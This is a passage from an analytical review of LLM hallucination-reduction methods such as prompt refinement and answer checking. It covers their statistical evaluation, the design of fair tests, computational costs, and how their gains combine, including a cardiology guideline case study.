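But Shim and colleagues used the same 500 questions for every method, so this calculation is too pessimistic. Most of the random variation comes from some questions being harder than others, and using the same questions removes much of it. The remaining uncertainty in the difference between methods depends on how many answers changed. POaaS must have corrected ten more answers than it made wrong, but it could have done so by changing as few as ten answers or many more.

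| Fixed | Spoiled | Net gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 60 | 50 | 10 | 0.39 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that the method fixed or spoiled. Each p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if fixing and spoiling an answer were equally likely. The improvement in the first row is unlikely to be chance, but the one in the last row could easily be. The POaaS paper doesn't report how many answers were fixed and how many were spoiled, so readers can't run the test. Those counts would also show how much harm the method did, which matters because a hospital might reject a system that spoils 50 good answers to fix 60 bad ones.

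Scores were higher with POaaS in all 12 comparisons, which covered six tests on two models. If POaaS had no effect and the tests were independent, this would happen about once in 4,096 tries. The tests aren't fully independent, because the two models answered the same questions, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the overall pattern. The size of the gain on any one test is much less certain. Only one gain, the smaller model's rise from 16.6% to 22.0% on biographies, is larger than its margin of error under the separate-questions calculation.

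These calculations account only for the choice of questions. They assume that the judge labels every answer correctly, and using more questions doesn't remove the judge's bias.

### Designing a fair test

A fair comparison of refinement and checking would need natural prompts as well as damaged ones. Researchers could collect faulty prompts from real users and ask those users what they meant. They could also damage clear prompts in known ways and keep the originals. Each level of damage would need its own unrefined baseline, which MPR's main tables lack. The comparison would also need clean prompts, because real users write many of them and a refiner can make them worse.

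Every method should use the same target model, with the same settings and access to the same documents. Each should also have the same computing budget, including the tokens that the refiner and checker use. Otherwise, a method may do better only because it makes more model calls. A useful baseline would be to sample several answers to the original prompt within the same budget and choose the most common one.

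Answers should be scored against the question the user intended, even when the refiner has changed it. A program can check answers that are a number or a name. For longer answers, a judge could compare each claim with evidence, as in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026). That study's judge labeled claims as supported, contradicted or unverifiable, then checked the unresolved ones against 346,691 medical passages that the tested systems couldn't access. The researchers also compared the judge's labels with those of human annotators. In a comparison of refinement and checking, annotators should label a sample of answers from each method without knowing which is which, so that the judge's errors don't favor one method.

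The published results should give the number of correct, wrong and abstained answers for each method. For long answers, they should also give the number of supported claims a method removed, since CoVe deleted over a third of the correct names in one test. True answers to the wrong question and clarifying questions should each have their own category. For clarifying questions, the results should also show whether the user's reply led to a correct answer.

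Researchers should also report how many answers each method fixed and how many it spoiled. If the methods are tested on the same questions and the result changes on 10% of them, a net gain of two percentage points becomes statistically significant at a little under 1,000 questions, compared with about 4,100 if they are tested on separate samples. These counts should be split by natural, damaged and clean prompts, because an average could hide that a refiner repairs bad prompts but spoils good ones.

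## What do the methods cost, and do their gains add up?

Refining a prompt usually adds a few calls to a small model, while checking an answer can add from two to well over a hundred calls, often to large models. The Korea University group reports that using both lowers the Hallucination Index (HI) more than using either one alone. This is plausible because the two kinds of method can fix errors with different causes. But the combined scores for Curative Prompt Refinement (CPR) are surprisingly good, and the best combined score for Multi-stage Prompt Refinement (MPR) only equals one that MPR reached alone in another test.

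### Model calls per question

The table shows how many calls each method adds to the one call needed for an ordinary answer. The figures are based on an eight-sentence answer for SelfCheckGPT and ten verification questions for chain-of-verification (CoVe).

| Method | Extra calls to the target model | Calls to other models |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0 | Up to 6 |
| MPR | 0 | About 10 |
| POaaS | 0 | 1.4 on average, perhaps more |
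| SelfCheckGPT, prompt variant, 20 samples | 20 | 160 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt variant, 4 samples | 4 | 32 |
| CoVe, joint | 2 | 0 |
| CoVe, factored | 12 | 0 |
| CoVe, factor-and-revise | 22 | 0 |

CPR's refiner corrects the prompt in one call and writes up to five descriptions. MPR needs one call to classify the error, up to three to repair it, and two per description, because the refiner writes each one and then judges whether it is good enough. Shim and colleagues don't give the number of descriptions, but three would bring the total to up to ten calls.

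Shim and colleagues report that POaaS averages 1.4 specialist calls, 0.95 seconds of delay and 48 extra prompt tokens. They don't explain whether the 1.4 includes calls to the guard model that reviews each specialist's output. If it doesn't, the true number could be twice as high. The paper's appendix describes the number of specialist calls as "often < 1", which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1.4.

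SelfCheckGPT takes much more computation. The articles that Manakul and colleagues tested averaged eight sentences and 185 tokens, so generating 20 samples adds about 3,700 tokens. The prompt variant then compares every sentence with every sample, which takes 160 calls and means processing more than 33,000 tokens. A small language model can't do this job, since LLaMA and a weaker version of GPT-3 failed at it. The variant based on natural language inference makes the same comparisons with a small classifier and is nearly as accurate, so Manakul and colleagues suggest that it may be the most practical choice.

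The number of calls CoVe adds depends on how many facts the draft contains. The biographies that Dhuliawala and colleagues tested averaged 16.6 facts. With one question per fact, factor-and-revise would add about 36 calls, as many as SelfCheckGPT with four samples.

Whether a small model adds little computation depends on the size of the target model. Computation per token is roughly proportional to a model's number of parameters. If all calls are equally long, ten calls to a 3-billion-parameter refiner take less than half as much computation as one call to a 70-billion-parameter target, but more than four times as much as one call to a 7-billion-parameter target. In the main POaaS tests, the specialists ran on Llama models like the target, so a specialist call didn't take much less computation per token than the answer.

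A checker can also use a cheaper model than the one that wrote the answer. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions about heart disease and GPT-4.1-mini check the answers against medical guidelines. They ran all the questions three times with each of four search configurations, producing 1,920 checked answers. The project cost $51.82, or about 2.7 cents per checked answer, presumably not counting the time of the doctor who reviewed the results.

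### Waiting time

How long a user waits depends on which calls can run in parallel, not just on how many there are. A refiner has to finish before the target model can start. SelfCheckGPT's samples require only the question, so a system with enough hardware can generate them alongside the main answer and run the comparisons in parallel. Factored CoVe can answer all its verification questions at once, but the draft, the questions, their answers and the revision still have to come one after another.

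The 0.95 seconds for POaaS is the delay on a server that was already running and handled one request at a time. The method is meant for phones, where it would probably take longer.

The MPR paper reports processing times in milliseconds for each method, alone and with MPR:

| Method | Alone | With MPR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPR | 1,215 | | |
| SelfCheckGPT | 1,541 | 1,478 | −63 |
| CoVe | 1,491 | 1,516 | +25 |
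| DRESS | 1,382 | 1,562 | +180 |
| MixAlign | 1,639 | 1,759 | +120 |

Adding MPR changes the time taken by between −63 and 180 milliseconds, and makes SelfCheckGPT faster. If MPR refines the prompt first and the other method then runs as usual, the change should be about the same in every row, because it should equal the time refinement takes. Even the 25 milliseconds for CoVe are hard to believe, since a small model can write only a few tokens in that time.

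A clearer prompt might lead to shorter answers, which take less time to generate and check. For SelfCheckGPT, this would have to save all the time spent on refinement and another 63 milliseconds. Shim and colleagues don't report answer lengths, the number of timed runs or a breakdown by step, so we can't test this explanation. They also give no time for an answer without any of the methods. The table therefore doesn't show how much delay MPR adds, only that the total was 12% to 26% shorter than with the other methods alone. (The MixAlign figure is also far below the 4.87 seconds of added delay in that method's own paper, though the models were different.)

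### What the combinations scored

Adding MPR to another method lowered HI in all four cases, to between 0.14 and 0.17, compared with 0.18 for MPR alone. The best combination was MPR with SelfCheckGPT, which had an HI of 0.14, a Content Quality Score (CQS) of 0.85 and a win rate of 94%. But in the ablation experiment, MPR alone scored 0.14, 0.83 and 93% on the same measures. The 0.04 difference between MPR's two HI scores is as large as the improvement attributed to SelfCheckGPT.

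Shim and colleagues report a much larger effect for CPR. On mildly ill-formed prompts, HI was 0.19 with SelfCheckGPT, 0.21 with CPR using Llama-2, and 0.03 with the two combined. On badly formed prompts, it was 0.37 with SelfCheckGPT, 0.23 with CPR, and 0.05 with the two combined.

A simple model helps to judge these numbers. Suppose each method removes a fixed share of the hallucination, whatever the other method has already removed. If $H_0$ is the baseline score without either method, and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the scores with one method each, the combined score should be

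$$H_{12} = H_0 \times \frac{H_1}{H_0} \times \frac{H_2}{H_0} = \frac{H_1 H_2}{H_0}$$

For example, if the baseline is 0.40 and each method alone halves it to 0.20, both together should bring it down to 0.10.

This is only a rough test, because HI is a judge model's rating and not a probability.

For CPR on the mild prompts, $H_1 H_2$ is 0.21 × 0.19, or about 0.04. Dividing by the baseline can only raise this, since HI never exceeds 1. The model therefore predicts a combined score of at least 0.04, and about 0.08 with the baseline of 0.51 from CPR's main test. The reported score is 0.03, which is below that minimum, and rounding doesn't explain the gap. On badly formed prompts, the minimum is 0.085, but the reported score is 0.05. If these scores are right, the two methods don't work independently, and the paper doesn't explain how they interact.

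One possible explanation is that CPR and SelfCheckGPT remove entirely different errors. The combined score would then be $H_1 + H_2 - H_0$, where $H_0$ is the baseline score and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the scores with each method alone. Baselines of 0.37 for the mild prompts and 0.55 for the badly formed ones are plausible and would produce exactly the reported combined scores of 0.03 and 0.05. SelfCheckGPT would then lower HI by 0.18 in both groups, while CPR would lower it by 0.16 on mild prompts and 0.32 on badly formed ones. This pattern would be expected if CPR fixed only errors caused by bad wording and SelfCheckGPT fixed only the rest. However, the paper doesn't report the baselines for the two groups, and even methods this different would probably fix some of the same errors.

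The quality scores are also hard to explain. On mild prompts, CQS was 0.58 with SelfCheckGPT and 0.62 with CPR, but 0.91 with both. If the combined system had lowered HI mainly by withholding doubtful answers, CQS should have fallen.

The same calculation for MPR gives the opposite result. The table uses the paper's two conflicting baselines, 0.30 from the ablation and 0.76 from the main SQuAD test.

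| Method added to MPR | HI alone | Predicted, baseline 0.30 | Predicted, baseline 0.76 | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| CoVe | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| DRESS | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| MixAlign | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

With a baseline of 0.30, SelfCheckGPT and MPR come close to working independently, and the other three combinations do worse than they would if their methods were independent. With a baseline of 0.76, all four combinations fall well short of that prediction, which suggests that the methods mostly fix the same errors.

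Of the four methods, MixAlign is the best alone and the worst in combination, while SelfCheckGPT is the reverse. This would make sense if MixAlign overlaps most with MPR, since both act on the prompt, and SelfCheckGPT overlaps least. The differences are only a few hundredths, though, so chance could have produced this order. Oddly, SelfCheckGPT combines much better with CPR than with MPR, which extends CPR.

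### Matching the method to the cause

Combining two methods helps most when they address different causes of error. Suppose misspelled prompts cause 30 of 100 false answers and unstable guesses cause the other 70. Alone, a refiner that fixes all 30 leaves 70 false answers, and a checker that fixes 50 of the guesses leaves 50. Together they leave 20, fewer than the 35 expected if their effects were independent. Two refiners that both fix only spelling would still leave 70.

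The table matches methods to five causes of error, based on the experiments with each method.

| Cause | Example | Likely to help | Unlikely to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | "traind" | Correcting the prompt | Sampling more answers to the same prompt |
| Ambiguity | "GAM" | Asking the user | Checking the facts in the finished answer |
| Unknown fact | An obscure person's birthday | Retrieval, or abstaining | Rewording the question |
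| Unstable guess | A different birthplace in each sample | Repeated sampling, or CoVe if the model has learned the fact | Correcting spelling |
| Repeated false belief | Always answering that 3691 isn't prime | Outside evidence, or a second model | Sampling the same question again |

The causes of hallucination overlap. A model that hasn't learned a person's birthday may give a different date each time, and repeated sampling can then flag the answer as unreliable but can't supply the right date.

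The software diagrams Rahmanian and colleagues studied show why different errors need different methods. When asked to design a system for a film shop, a model added a supplier that wasn't in the requirements. In another case, it planned a bank account with a number and a balance, but left the number out of the diagram. Their stricter prompt could prevent the invented supplier, and their review could catch the missing account number, but using the review as well as the prompt didn't raise the average score.

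### Systems that measure each part

POaaS gives the clearest measurements of how gains add up, although all of its specialists act before the model answers. On prompts with 10% of the words deleted, the Cleaner, Paraphraser and Fact-Adder raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy by 5.8, 0.8 and 0.4 points when used alone, and by 7.0 points, exactly the sum, when used together. On clean prompts, the separate gains add up to 3.4 points, but the full system gained only 2.3, perhaps because the Paraphraser and Fact-Adder helped with some of the same questions.

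In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2026) examined systems in which one model rewrites retrieved passages and another, usually smaller, model answers from them. In some versions, a third model checked the rewritten text and could change unsupported sentences. The researchers deleted the correct answer from the rewritten text and, for comparison, a different phrase of the same length. Deleting the answer lowered F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 28 to 64 points more than deleting the other phrase. This difference was about as large with the extra check as without it.

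Much of the benefit of rewriting thus came from the rewriter finding the answer and putting it where the second model could use it. This is still useful, since the original passages are long and contain many distractions, but it means that a preparatory step can largely answer the question itself. In two of the four setups, the rewriter had 72 billion parameters and the answering model had 7 billion, so rewriting also took more computation than answering. The same test would be informative for CPR and MPR, whose descriptions could contain the answer to the user's question.

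Methods can also interfere with each other. *Do I Really Know?* combined a check that makes a model abstain when it is unsure with a prompt change that placed another question and its answer before the user's question, to disturb the model's usual response. The check alone reduced the number of correct answers, and adding the prompt change reduced it further. Because the change was meant to disturb the model rather than repair the prompt, the result is weak evidence about MPR, but it shows that a checker's behavior can depend on what the prompt contains.

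Joseph's CoVe-RAG+, which adds retrieval to CoVe, would be the most direct example of a two-stage system. But the experiment doesn't include a baseline that omits both methods, and its FActScores duplicate those in the original CoVe paper.

### Repeating a check

A system can also combine a checker with itself by running it several times. In the cardiology study, a single run found 36% to 41% of the hallucinations, depending on how the system searched the guidelines, while three runs together found 71% to 80%. If each run finds a share $p$ of the errors independently, three runs should find

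$$1-(1-p)^3$$

This predicts 73% to 80%, very close to the result. However, if GPT-5.4 wrote new answers for each run, some errors may have turned up only once because the model made them only once. Repeating the check also triples its cost and makes it more likely to flag correct statements.

Masimov and colleagues reviewed all 606 claims that the checker flagged on its first pass and found that only 284 were hallucinations. Another 235 were mistakes by the checker, 50 differed from the guidelines because they followed another source, and 37 reflected a different version of a guideline. Checking answers against documents can therefore lead to changes in statements that were already correct.

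The system rewrote flagged claims and checked them again, which reduced genuine errors in the final answers to 1.7%. The corrections introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that remained. The 1.7% probably covers only errors that the checker flagged. The doctor also reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted, without seeing its verdicts, and an estimated 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong (range 0.7% to 6.7%). At that rate, an answer with ten accepted claims would have about a 28% chance of containing at least one missed error, if the errors were independent.

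False alarms also limit what a checker can add after a good refiner. In the earlier example of 1,000 sentences, the detector flagged 160 false sentences and 120 true ones. If a refiner first halved the number of false sentences to 100, the same detector would flag 80 false sentences and 135 true ones and would cost just as much to run.
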